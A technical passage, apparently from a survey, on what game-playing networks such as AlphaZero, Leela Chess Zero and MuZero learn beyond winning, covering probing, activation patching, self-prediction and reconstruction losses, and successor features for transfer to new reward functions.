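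Even an untrained network can make some facts easier to read, because it mixes the input into thousands of new combinations and a few will be useful by luck. A probe on a network with random parameters measures this effect. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) used a different control for Hex, a game in which two players fill cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. It moved every cell to a new place, in the same way on all boards. The scrambled boards contain the same information but none of the patterns that matter in Hex. If a probe identifies a pattern 90 per cent of the time on real boards and 60 per cent on scrambled ones, only the 30-point difference counts as evidence about the network.

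These controls can show that training made a fact readable, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they run the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, then insert one activation from the altered run into the original run. If the probability of the best move drops, the activation contained something that the choice of move depended on.

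A probe may be able to read a fact from the network because predicting the result requires it. The fact may instead be correlated with something the prediction requires. If the network stores only that correlate, the probe estimates the fact from it and will fail wherever the correlation doesn't hold. The architecture may also carry the fact along. Each layer of AlphaZero's network adds its output to a copy of its input, so details of the board can pass through many layers without being used.

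### Human concepts in chess and Hex

McGrath and colleagues took most of their high-level concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation function adds up scores for features such as mobility and threats. They added 116 more specific concepts, such as forks and pins, and probed every layer of AlphaZero's network at many points in a training run of a million steps. Many concepts became more readable from around 32,000 steps, when the network's preferred opening moves were also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results.

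The concepts reached the activations in different ways. Whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move is something AlphaZero needs to know, because the network has to estimate the result before any search. This fact became steadily easier to read from one layer to the next, and McGrath and colleagues take it as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead. The number of pieces each player has, on the other hand, was readable at every layer, at every stage of training and in the raw input, so training need not have had anything to do with it. (The difference between the two players' counts became readable only after training.)

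From 64,000 training steps onwards, probes after the tenth layer could predict Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75, although AlphaZero had never seen that score. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions with the largest errors. In all 12 where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a capture in progress because Stockfish's search will handle it, but AlphaZero's network has to take the capture into account. The probe had apparently found AlphaZero's own judgement of the position, which correlates with Stockfish's score.

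Some facts, including the threats on the board and the difference in pieces, were much easier to read from the early layers than from the later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these facts for further calculations and then discards them, or stores them in a more complicated form. An engineer reusing AlphaZero's knowledge for another purpose might therefore find more of it in the middle of the network than at the end. A few concepts, many of them about pawns, could not be predicted from any layer. The network may still have contained them, because the penalty on the probe's weights makes it hard to read anything spread over many squares.

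Most of the concepts this study looked for came from chess players and programmers, who had chosen them because they help players win. The study was therefore unlikely to find much knowledge that isn't needed to win.

Dead cells in Hex are a better candidate. A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whoever fills it. Filling one wastes a move, but this doesn't change the result if the game is already decided. Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each pattern they studied, including dead cells and patterns that help a player connect pieces. They also tested AlphaZero's play on 100 boards per pattern, built so that it had to use the pattern to win or, for dead cells, avoid filling them.

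By the end of training, AlphaZero could use all the helpful patterns to win. Its activations encoded dead cells, where a move cannot affect the game, less clearly, and it still played in them in 25 per cent of the relevant tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that it has no reason to avoid a wasted move if the outcome stays the same. One would expect this from a loss that depends only on game results and on search aimed at winning. But dead cells are only one kind of fact about the game, and Lovering and colleagues did not intervene on the activations to test whether poor encoding caused the poor moves.

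They also found that AlphaZero had learned the layout of the board. This network receives the cells as a flat list that doesn't indicate which ones are neighbours. Its first layer assigns a vector to each cell, and three-quarters of the way through training, the cells with the most similar vectors were nearly always neighbours on the board. AlphaZero needs to know the layout to win at Hex, but this knowledge would be just as useful in any other game on the same board, so what an agent learns for one goal can still be general.

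People can also learn from what AlphaZero has stored. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) found that AlphaZero's games contain features that human games lack. They used its training history to pick out complex positions, extracted new concepts from its activations, and confirmed with four of the world's top grandmasters that people could understand and apply them. They note that AlphaZero and human players have different objectives, since AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions assuming optimal play. But the grandmasters were still studying the concepts to play good chess, which is also what AlphaZero used them for.

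### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

The best causal evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program with the same basic design as AlphaZero. Its network gives each of the 64 squares its own vector, so researchers can investigate which squares' vectors store a piece of information. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied this network without its search, on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate. The network has to choose the first of these three moves.

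Jenner and colleagues patched one square at a time. Patching the third move's destination in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to 37 per cent. A probe predicted the third move's destination 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent in an untrained copy of the network.

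They also found a path the information takes. Attention heads in Leela's layers pass information between squares, and one head in the twelfth layer often links the destination of the third move to that of the first. Setting this link to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

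Leela needs this look-ahead to choose good moves, and the future it represents is the one in which both sides play well. In a version of chess where players try to lose their pieces, the same sequence would be the wrong one to follow. Other parts of the network look less tied to winning. Jenner and colleagues found that 78 of the 360 attention heads link squares by the moves of a knight, bishop or rook, and how these pieces move does not depend on the player's goal. The architecture helped here too, because Leela's designers had labelled each square with the squares a piece could reach from it in one move.

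The puzzles were unusually hard, and in 83 per cent of them the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, so Leela may look ahead less in quiet positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela's look-ahead varies a lot with the type of position. It also found signs of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was hard to read, and evidence that Leela considers more than one line of play. Probes could also read the opponent's replies, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that Leela uses them to choose a move.

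A fact can influence the output without deciding it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's final move-choosing step to its earlier layers to see which move it would pick if the calculation stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the correct move but the final output was different. Look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. A probe could read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that Leela solved, and removing the link that Jenner and colleagues had found made the correct move less likely. The part of the network that estimates the game's result rated the correct move above the chosen one in 97 per cent of cases.

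The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of these puzzles, and Leela's last layers increasingly shift probability towards safe moves. Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered the right move in 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change solved 519 more but made the network fail 129 that it had previously solved. When they ran the search used in training, it put an average of 93 per cent of its visits on the correct move, so the training target did not cause the errors. Leela had probably learned to prefer safe moves because they suit ordinary games, and it applied that preference in rare positions where it is wrong. A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the relevant knowledge.

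### What survives in MuZero's imagined positions

Leela and AlphaZero start every evaluation from an actual board. In MuZero's search, only the first latent state comes from one, and the dynamics function, g, has to carry forward whatever the later predictions need. This makes MuZero a sharper test of what a goal-trained model keeps. (Networks trained on written lists of moves, without any board, offer a similar test.)

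The test still needs a baseline, because a network could keep a Gomoku board readable by copying, without having learned much about the game. In Gomoku, players try to place five stones in a row, and stones never move once placed. The board after five moves is the old board with five more stones, and g receives the position of each new stone as an action. The test is harder in Go, where players can capture stones, and in Atari games, where many objects move by themselves.

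In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car's true state consists of its position and velocity, and the latent state had four numbers in the version they plotted. The encoded states formed a curved sheet that preserved much of the layout of the real ones, although no term in the loss required this. States with similar positions and velocities could still be far apart on the sheet if the car needed a long manoeuvre to get from one to the other. The time needed to reach the top depends on both position and velocity, so encoding both helps a model predict values well.

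De Vries and colleagues then traced the same trajectory in two ways, once by encoding the real observation at every step and once by encoding only the first observation and applying g repeatedly with the same actions. The two paths went through completely different regions of the latent space, and the same thing happened repeatedly in other runs. MuZero's loss allows this because it only requires the prediction function to give the right answers in both regions. The same car position can therefore have different representations depending on whether it was encoded from an observation or produced by g. A probe trained on states encoded from observations could fail on states produced by g, even if they contain the same information.

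To bring the paths together, de Vries and colleagues tried adding one of two terms to the loss:

‖h(o_{t+k}) − sᵏ‖² (self-prediction loss)

‖o_{t+k} − d(sᵏ)‖² (reconstruction loss)

Here sᵏ is the latent state after k imagined steps, h(o_{t+k}) is the encoding of the observation that actually followed, and d is a decoder. The self-prediction loss was kept from changing those later encodings, so it could only move g's predictions towards them. Both terms brought the paths closer together.

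Neither improved results on Cart Pole, which MuZero solved about 75 per cent of the time. Both made it learn faster on MountainCar, where rewards are rare, but final performance was the same. De Vries and colleagues also tested how long the agents could act without a new observation, using a single run of each version. All of them could solve MountainCar when they saw the real state only once every 10 steps, despite having trained on three-step rollouts. Only the version with the self-prediction loss and a latent state of four numbers could go 200 steps, a whole attempt, without a new observation.

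In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Hung Guei and colleagues applied the decoder to larger games. They trained MuZero on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong, and decoded its latent states after up to 20 imagined steps. In the board games, the decoded stones were accurate after a few steps but blurred by the twentieth. The Atari images deteriorated sooner, especially the small moving objects. Positions from early in training, which the finished agents rarely reached, were also decoded less accurately, much as He and colleagues found larger value errors for unfamiliar plans.

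Some of MuZero's imagined positions in Gomoku were impossible because the search had continued after one side had won. In one example, White completes five in a row after Black has already done so. The decoded boards for such positions were blurry, but the predicted values still accurately reflected who had won for about 10 steps beyond the end of the game.

Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the rest of the network, so the decoder's errors also changed the latent states. These decoded boards therefore do not show what MuZero would have kept by itself, and the stones may be readable partly because of the reconstruction loss. In Breakout, the decoded images were mostly wrong when this loss had a low weight and much better when it had a high one. The agent's score stayed between 331 and 384 across all settings, with no clear trend, so the agent did not need the detail that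 the extra loss added.

A decoder can also miss something that the agent does need. In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball even when it decoded a real observation. The agent still scored 359 points, which requires hitting the ball, so the latent state almost certainly contained some information about where the ball was. The ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out hardly increases the reconstruction loss.

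### Facts that winning does not need

There is little evidence that networks trained to win learn facts that don't help them win. They learn a lot about their games, including general facts such as which cells are neighbours, but most of what these studies found is useful for winning. The clearest exceptions are details that AlphaZero retains from its input and details that MuZero retains because of a reconstruction loss. Board games also contain few irrelevant facts for a network to learn.

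Experimenters could give each Go board a border in a random colour that never affects the game, train MuZero without a decoder, freeze it, and train probes to read the colour from imagined positions. Repeating the test with an untrained dynamics function would show how much of the colour survives through copying alone. If probes could read the stones but not the colour from the trained model, its training on results would be the likely reason. If they could read both, the model would encode at least some information that its goal did not require.

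None of the probing studies described here gave a network a different objective, so they don't show whether such knowledge would help with another goal. Even the altered version of Leela was still used to find the winning move. Leela's layers would be a good place to test this, with a game that has the same pieces and moves but is won by the first player to lose everything. Researchers could freeze the network, train a small new output on each layer to play this game, and compare the results with those of the same outputs trained on an untrained network and on the raw board.

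## Why later systems added self-prediction and reconstruction losses

Many of MuZero's successors train their models on more than rewards, values and actions. Some add a self-prediction loss, which compares predicted latent states with the encodings of later observations, and others add a reconstruction loss, which compares decoded observations with real ones. Although neither loss includes the reward, either can be added solely to help the agent learn its original task sooner, so adding one is not necessarily a move away from task-shaped models.

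### Too little to learn from

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested MuZero on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. MuZero's median score was 22.7 per cent of the human level, although it had easily beaten human testers after training on billions of frames.

Ye and colleagues attribute the problem to the training targets. The reward is one number per step and is nearly always zero in many games, and the network's value estimates are poor early in training. The search that produces the policy targets also uses the same model it is supposed to improve.

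If nobody scores during five steps of Pong, all five reward targets are 0, and the value targets are mostly the network's own estimates. These targets barely constrain the 2,304 numbers in the latent state of this version of MuZero. In terms of value equivalence, many wrong models still fit because the agent has encountered only a few policies and value functions so far.

### EfficientZero

Ye and colleagues' own system, EfficientZero, keeps MuZero's losses and adds a self-prediction loss. For one step it works as follows:

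1. The representation function encodes the current images as s_t. The dynamics function takes s_t and the action, and predicts the next latent state, ŝ_{t+1}.

2. The representation function also encodes the images that really came next, which gives s_{t+1}.

3. A small network called the projector, P₁, turns each of these latent states into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Another small network, the predictor P₂, then processes the vector that came from ŝ_{t+1}.

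4. The loss compares the results:

−cos( P₂(P₁(ŝ_{t+1})), sg(P₁(s_{t+1})) )

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96, and doubling the first to (6, 8) leaves it unchanged. Stop-gradient, written sg, treats the target as a fixed vector, so training adjusts the network to improve the prediction and not to make the target easier to predict. EfficientZero applies this loss to five imagined steps in a row.

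Two other changes affect the value estimates. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over several steps, because it is easier to see that a Pong player will miss the ball than to say in which frame the point will be lost. It also corrects the value targets from old games, using fewer of the recorded rewards and a new search from the point where they stop. Ye and colleagues removed each change in turn and measured scores relative to human players:

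| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 194.3% | 109.0% |
| Without the self-prediction loss | 88.1% | 34.0% |
| Without predicting total rewards | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| Without correcting old value targets | 147.5% | 83.6% |
| MuZero | 56.2% | 22.7% |

In 2021, EfficientZero became the first agent to beat the human average with so little play. Its self-prediction loss contributed most and raised the score in 21 of the 26 games. But results for single games vary a lot. Without the loss, EfficientZero scored 237 in Breakout in these experiments and only 12 in another set with slightly less training.

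In a bachelor's thesis, *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero*, Popovici (2025) added each loss separately to MuZero and trained it on three games from the same benchmark. This tests what each loss does alone, which removing a part from a finished system does not. Self-prediction improved the average score in Pong and Breakout but lowered it in Ms. Pac-Man. Reconstruction did not improve it in any of the three. The effect also varied erratically with the weight of the loss. In Pong, self-prediction worked best at weights of 2 and 8 and worse in between.

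With five or ten runs per setting, these results are only suggestive. But Popovici's plain MuZero scored 7.4 in Pong (on a scale from −21 to 21), while Ye and colleagues' version scored −6.7. Differences in implementation can evidently matter as much as an extra loss, and part of EfficientZero's lead over MuZero may come from a weak baseline. Comparing EfficientZero with and without self-prediction avoids this problem.

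### How a representation can collapse

An encoder can make the next latent state perfectly predictable by giving every observation the same latent state, but that state then contains no information. In *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied why training usually avoids this solution.

One of their examples has two states, and the agent moves to the other state 90 per cent of the time. Suppose the encoder represents the states by the numbers 1 and −1. From the first state, the average next number is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, so the best predictor multiplies by −0.8. Its average squared error is

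0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1.8² = 0.36

Shrinking the encodings to 0.1 and −0.1 would reduce the error to 0.0036, and shrinking them to zero would eliminate it, but the model would predict the world no better than before.

With a stop-gradient, the encodings don't change, because the predictions are already right on average and changing an encoding would make them worse against fixed targets. Without it, training also moves each target towards its prediction, which shrinks both encodings towards zero.

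Tang and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear models. When the predictor is the best one for the current encodings, its errors are uncorrelated with those encodings. Training changes the encodings in proportion to these errors, so each small change is at right angles to the representation and rotates it without shrinking it. Two latent numbers that start out different therefore cannot become copies of each other.

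The proof requires both the stop-gradient and a predictor that learns much faster than the encoder. Tang and colleagues tested this on 100 randomly generated environments, representing each state with two latent numbers. These numbers stayed nearly independent when both conditions held, and grew more alike when the researchers removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor. In practice, the predictor is usually a smaller network than the encoder, so it can learn faster.

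Reward prediction also helps prevent EfficientZero's latent states from collapsing to a constant, because a constant state could not predict rewards that differ between situations. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, however, every reward is zero until the agent first scores. Until then, preventing collapse depends largely on the stop-gradient and the predictor.

### What self-prediction keeps

Preventing collapse does not determine what the latent state will contain. Tang and colleagues worked out what it contains in a simple case, where the policy is fixed, all states are equally common in the data, and the agent is as likely to move from one state to another as to move back.

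An eigenvector of the transition matrix assigns a number to each state so that the expected next number is always the current one times a fixed factor, the eigenvalue. In the example above, the numbers 1 and −1 form an eigenvector with eigenvalue −0.8. Training moves the latent state towards the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, because those are the most predictable, though it does not always reach them.

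Suppose the lights in the delivery robot's corridor are red or blue and have no effect on the job. Red is coded as 1 and blue as −1. If the lights change once in a hundred steps on average, the expected next value is 0.98 times the current one, and self-prediction will tend to keep the colour. If the lights take a random colour at every step, that factor is 0, and self-prediction does not favour keeping the colour. Reconstruction has to encode the colour in both cases because it appears in the image.

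The reward plays no part in which facts self-prediction keeps, but the policy does, because the agent produces the transitions by following its policy. Self-prediction can therefore keep facts the task does not need, but it is still limited by the behaviour the task led to.

Self-prediction can also lead a model to keep the wrong information for the task. In *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Kang and colleagues, 2022), an agent trained with self-prediction consistently misjudged the values of its imagined states. Yue and colleagues added a loss that makes the action values of a predicted latent state match those of the real one. They kept the self-prediction loss as well, because value estimates are too inaccurate early in training to guide the model by themselves.

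### What each loss requires

Tang and colleagues' analysis describes what training tends to produce. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, ask what a latent state must contain if the training succeeds completely. They compare three standards:

- A value-sufficient latent state determines the value of every action under the best policy. This is the Q*-irrelevance of the older work on state abstraction.
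- A self-predictive latent state determines the expected reward and the probabilities of the next latent state, given the action.
- An observation-predictive latent state determines the expected reward and the probabilities of the next observation. The agent must also be able to update it from each new observation without going back over its history.

Ni and colleagues prove that an observation-predictive latent state is always self-predictive, and that a self-predictive one is always value-sufficient. If the agent knows the probability of each observation and how each would update its latent state, it can calculate the probability of each next latent state. If it can predict rewards and next latent states, it can repeat the Bellman update until it converges to the correct values.

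A self-predictive latent state is not necessarily observation-predictive. It can omit the colour of the corridor lights, which an observation-predictive state cannot, because the robot can predict everything else in the self-predictive state without it.

This difference matters when the goal changes. Suppose the robot's new job is to enter the office only when the lights are red. The self-predictive latent state that was enough for the old job is now useless for deciding when to enter. A latent state that predicts all observations exactly would be enough for this job and for any other whose rewards can be calculated from observations and actions. In principle, reconstruction is therefore better suited to learning knowledge that is useful across goals. In practice, a decoder can fail to reconstruct the ball in Breakout, as the experiments on MuZero's latent states showed, and no loss reaches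 zero on real images.

Ni and colleagues also found that a value-trained agent with self-prediction does not need a separate loss for rewards. If its values and latent predictions are exact, the expected reward is

R(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ E[ max_{a′} Q(z′, a′) ]

where z is the latent state and z′ the next one. For the delivery robot, driving forward is worth 7.56 and leads to a state worth 9.51 on average. The reward is therefore 7.56 − 0.9 × 9.51 = −1, the battery cost of one attempt.

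So an engineer could recover the old reward from such an agent and replace it with a new one, even if the agent had never stored the reward separately. The agent would have to recompute its values, but it could keep its predictions of what follows from each action. The swap would still fail if the new reward depended on information missing from the latent state.

### With a decoder and without one

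Later systems have followed both approaches. TD-MPC, a system for continuous control, and its successor TD-MPC2 have no decoder. Ni and colleagues classify TD-MPC with EfficientZero, as a system that learns from rewards, values and self-prediction. They label MuZero "unknown" because accurate rewards and values alone don't guarantee that its latent states predict one another. TD-MPC computes its self-prediction target with a slowly updated average of earlier encoders, which is another way to keep the target from moving with the prediction.

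*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) instead groups EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 with MuZero as models that keep only what Bellman updates require. Ni and colleagues' classification fits better because EfficientZero's loss, unlike MuZero's, penalizes a model that reaches the right value through a latent state different from the one that actually followed.

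The Dreamer systems use a decoder. DreamerV3 (*Nature*, 2025) trains its latent state partly by reconstructing observations, and its policy is then trained on sequences imagined with the model. Ni and colleagues list Dreamer's immediate predecessor among the observation-predictive methods. These methods can let training adjust the self-prediction target too, because a constant latent state could not reproduce the images.

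Neither approach clearly performs better. Ye and colleagues compared EfficientZero with the first Dreamer on three simulated control tasks, with 100,000 steps on each. EfficientZero scored 813, 952 and 942, and Dreamer scored 326, 314 and 246, but the systems differ in much more than their decoders. Even MuZero, which has neither extra loss, beat Dreamer on two of the three tasks. DreamerV3 has since passed the human level on Atari 100k as well, according to Popovici.

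Some newer world models, including DreamerV4's, learn without rewards. Kim also describes models such as V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, which learn by predicting encodings instead of images. He warns that such a model may predict well without arranging its latent states in a way that helps an agent search for a plan.

### New levels and new tasks

An agent that has learned more about its world should cope better with changes to it. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* tested this on new levels in Procgen, where the aim of each game stays much the same, and on new reward functions for a simulated robot arm in Meta-World.

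The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, added three losses to MuZero, one at a time: self-prediction, reconstruction, and a contrastive loss, which trains the model to distinguish unrelated observations from those that actually followed. The reconstruction loss included an extra penalty for the pixel with the largest error in each image, to keep the decoder from leaving out small objects that are hard to predict.

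On unseen Procgen levels, MuZero's average score rose from 0.50 to 0.57 with reconstruction, 0.63 with the contrastive loss and 0.64 with self-prediction. The contrastive version matched plain MuZero's final score with a third of the training data. Among agents that did equally well on the training levels, those trained with the extra losses also tended to do better on unseen levels, so faster learning does not explain the whole gain.

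Self-supervised learning also helped more when the training data were more varied. It barely helped with only 10 training levels, but helped a great deal with 100 or more.

To see what had changed in the model, the researchers gave plain MuZero a decoder that could not alter its latent states. In the game Chaser, this decoder could locate the player's character precisely in the current latent state but not in those imagined for later steps. With the reconstruction loss, the model tracked the character over several steps. Ye and colleagues found something similar when they trained a decoder on a frozen EfficientZero. The decoder could recover the basic picture from imagined states when the model used self-prediction, but only the current image when it did not.

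EfficientZero's result has two possible explanations. Without self-prediction, imagined states may have lost the information, or they may have stored it in a different form from encoded states, as de Vries and colleagues saw in MountainCar. Ye and colleagues favour an explanation like the second, but they also say the self-prediction loss gives the dynamics function more to learn from.

The character's position matters in Chaser because the player has to steer it through a maze. If plain MuZero did lose track of that position, the reward and value losses had failed to train the model to represent information the task required. The extra loss would then have improved the model for the original goal, even if it taught nothing useful for other goals.

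The Meta-World results point the same way. Reconstruction had made almost no difference when the agents first met the new reward functions. The researchers then let the agents train on the new tasks for 10 million steps. This is how often they succeeded at the end:

| Agent | After training on 10 tasks | After training on 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 80.1% | 78.1% |
| MuZero | 94.1% | 76.7% |
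| MuZero with reconstruction | 97.5% | 81.7% |

The final scores slightly favour reconstruction, but it gave no benefit when the researchers added up how far each agent's success rate fell short throughout this training. Pretraining helped agents learn the new tasks more efficiently than starting from scratch, and it helped about as much without reconstruction.

### Changing the reward with the encoder frozen

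These tests are inconclusive because the agents could change their encoders while learning the new tasks. A model that had kept the relevant information and one that had to relearn it might score similarly. Freezing the encoder would distinguish the two cases. Kim recommends comparing frozen and adapted models on the same control tasks, but his paper is conceptual and reports no such experiment. Ye and colleagues froze their networks only to decode images, under the original reward.

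The evidence so far therefore supports the extra losses mainly as a way to learn a task from less data and to handle new versions of it. EfficientZero achieved its gains with two hours of play per game and an unchanged reward. All three losses helped on Procgen, where the goal stayed the same, but most of their advantage disappeared when the goal changed in Meta-World. If the agents' main difficulty there was discovering the new rewards, even a much better model would have helped little.

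MuZero's reward, value and policy losses continue to shape the encoder after self-prediction is added. That can be a disadvantage if the reward changes during training, as the collapsed latent states of the robot controller MPAIL2 suggested.

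## Successor features: storing dynamics and reward weights separately

Successor features split the value function into two parts, which makes an agent's stored values easier to update for a new goal. One part predicts what the agent will encounter, and the other specifies how much each thing is worth.

### Counting future visits

The idea goes back to the successor representation, which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. It records, for a fixed policy, how many times the agent can expect to visit each state s′ after starting in state s, with later visits discounted:

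M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′) ]

Here 1(sₜ = s′) is 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. The value of s is the sum of the counts, each multiplied by the reward in its state.

If the delivery robot always drives forward, with γ at 0.9 and the path blocked one time in five, its discounted visits starting from the corridor are 1.22 for the corridor, 0.878 for the office and 0 for the dock. Each attempt gives a reward of −1 and the office gives 10, so the corridor is worth −1.22 + 8.78 = 7.56, as before. The counts contain more information than that total. Anyone who knows the discount can recover the chance of a blocked path from the corridor count, since 1.22 equals 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.2).

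An agent can learn these counts the way it learns values, because they follow a similar Bellman update. The count of visits to s′ starting from s is 1 if s is s′ (0 otherwise) plus the discounted expected count from the next state. Dayan wanted good representations for learning values, and he reasoned that states with similar futures should have similar representations.

### From visits to features

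An agent that sees camera images cannot keep a count for every possible state. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with features, a list of numbers φ that describes each step. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, r = φ · w, where the weights w express the goal. The value of an action then becomes

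Q(s, a) = E[ φₜ · w + γ φₜ₊₁ · w + … ] = E[ φₜ + γ φₜ₊₁ + … ] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the sum. This leaves ψ, the vector of successor features, which contains the expected discounted sum of each feature under the policy.

Leave out the robot's battery cost for a moment and use two features, one that is 1 in the office and one that is 1 at the dock. The successor features of its two actions, and their values for two jobs, are:

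| Action | ψ, office | ψ, dock | Delivery, w = (10, 2) | Recharging, w = (2, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive forward | 0.88 | 0 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Turn back | 0 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 9.0 |

The new weights change which action is best, and the robot can work this out without new trips or search. A third feature that counts attempts, with a weight of −1, would restore the battery penalty and the earlier values of 7.56 and 0.8.

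A standard value-learning method can learn ψ by using features in place of rewards, and ordinary regression from features to observed rewards can learn w. Proper value equivalence requires a policy's value to be correct for one reward, whereas exact successor features give its correct value for every reward that is a linear combination of the features.

### Reusing old policies

Knowing what an old policy is worth under a new reward is not the same as knowing the best policy. Barreto and colleagues therefore store successor features for several old policies and combine them by generalised policy improvement. For new weights w, the agent calculates the value of each action under every stored policy, then takes the action with the highest value found:

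π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

If the successor features are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every old policy in every state. It can be better than all of them, since one old policy may be best in one part of a building and another elsewhere. If the estimated values are wrong by up to ε, the combined policy can fall short of the best old policy by at most 2ε / (1 − γ).

Barreto and colleagues also compared the combined policy with the best possible policy for the new task. When the stored policies are optimal for old weights wⱼ, the loss is at most

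2 / (1 − γ) × ( φ_max × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. An agent should therefore do well on a task close to one it has already solved. The guarantee is weak in absolute terms, though. For the robot's two features, going from delivery to recharging changes the weights by a distance of 11.3, so the bound allows a loss of 226, even though no policy in the corridor is worth more than 9.

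In the original experiments, agents performed much better than the bound guarantees. In one experiment, the agent crossed four rooms to reach a goal and could pick up three kinds of objects on the way. The reward for each kind changed every 20,000 steps, creating a sequence of 250 tasks. Agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of agents using another method that also reused old policies, and those agents earned about twice as much as Q-learning agents.

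In the other experiment, a simulated arm had to reach 12 targets but trained on only four. While it practised one target, it improved at all the others, including the eight it never trained on. However, its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already given it the features it needed for the eight new ones.

### Where the old goal remains

The weights are easy to replace, but ψ depends on a policy the agent learned for an earlier goal. Suppose the robot stands at a junction, where it can go to the dock or enter a hall. One door in the hall leads to the office and another to a storeroom. The robot learned to deliver to the office, so its policy always takes the office door. The rewards then change to 10 for the storeroom, 1 for the dock and 0 for the office.

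Going through the hall to the storeroom is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, and going to the dock is worth 0.9. But the successor features for entering the hall are computed for a policy that then takes the office door, so their storeroom entry is zero and the robot goes to the dock. If it started in the hall, it would correctly choose the storeroom, provided it had tried that door before. Its successor features are accurate, but they describe only the futures that follow from pursuing the old goal. Generalised policy improvement solves the problem only if some stored policy already visits the storeroom.

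A second limit is that the agent can only express rewards that are weighted sums of its features. Suppose one feature is 1 in the office and another is 1 when the corridor lights are red. A reward for being in the office only when the lights are red is the product of these two features, so no pair of weights can express it. Regression would give the agent the nearest reward it can express. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extended the performance guarantees to rewards that are not weighted sums of the features. But errors in the approximate reward add up over time, just as errors in Bellman updates do.

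Barreto and colleagues point out that their assumption allows any reward, because a designer can make the reward itself a feature. But a feature chosen that way is as task-shaped as anything in MuZero. In one version of the four-room experiment, the agent learned its features from the rewards of the first 20 tasks. It reached good performance sooner than the version with exact features, possibly because the learned features were active nearly everywhere and so gave it more to learn from. However, nothing in this training would lead the features to represent a fact that affected none of those 20 rewards.

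Successor features therefore build on the formal separability of the environment but achieve only partial internal separability, because w contains the current goal while ψ and often φ still contain traces of earlier goals. They achieve practical separability for new goals that the features can express and the stored policies serve well.

### Preparing for every goal in advance

Zero-shot reinforcement learning is meant to remove these traces. The agent first learns from transitions without rewards. When somebody later specifies a reward, the agent must act well without further learning or planning.

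Universal successor features, which Borsa and colleagues proposed in 2018, replace the library of old policies with one network. It takes a weight vector z as an extra input and learns the successor features of a policy meant for exactly those weights:

π_z(s) = argmaxₐ ψ(s, a, z) · z

During training, the program draws many values of z at random. Given a new reward, it finds the weights by regression and uses them as z. If training has succeeded and the reward lies in the span of the features, the resulting policy is optimal. The robot at the junction would now use the successor features of a policy heading for the storeroom and enter the hall.

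Successor features still require a choice of φ. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains that several zero-shot methods share this framework and differ in the features they choose. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) tested ten ways of obtaining features without rewards, and most gave inconsistent results. The exception was Laplacian eigenfunctions, which are calculated from the environment's transitions and vary smoothly between states that are easy to reach from one another.

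Forward-backward representations avoid choosing φ separately. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, train two networks, F and B, so that for every z

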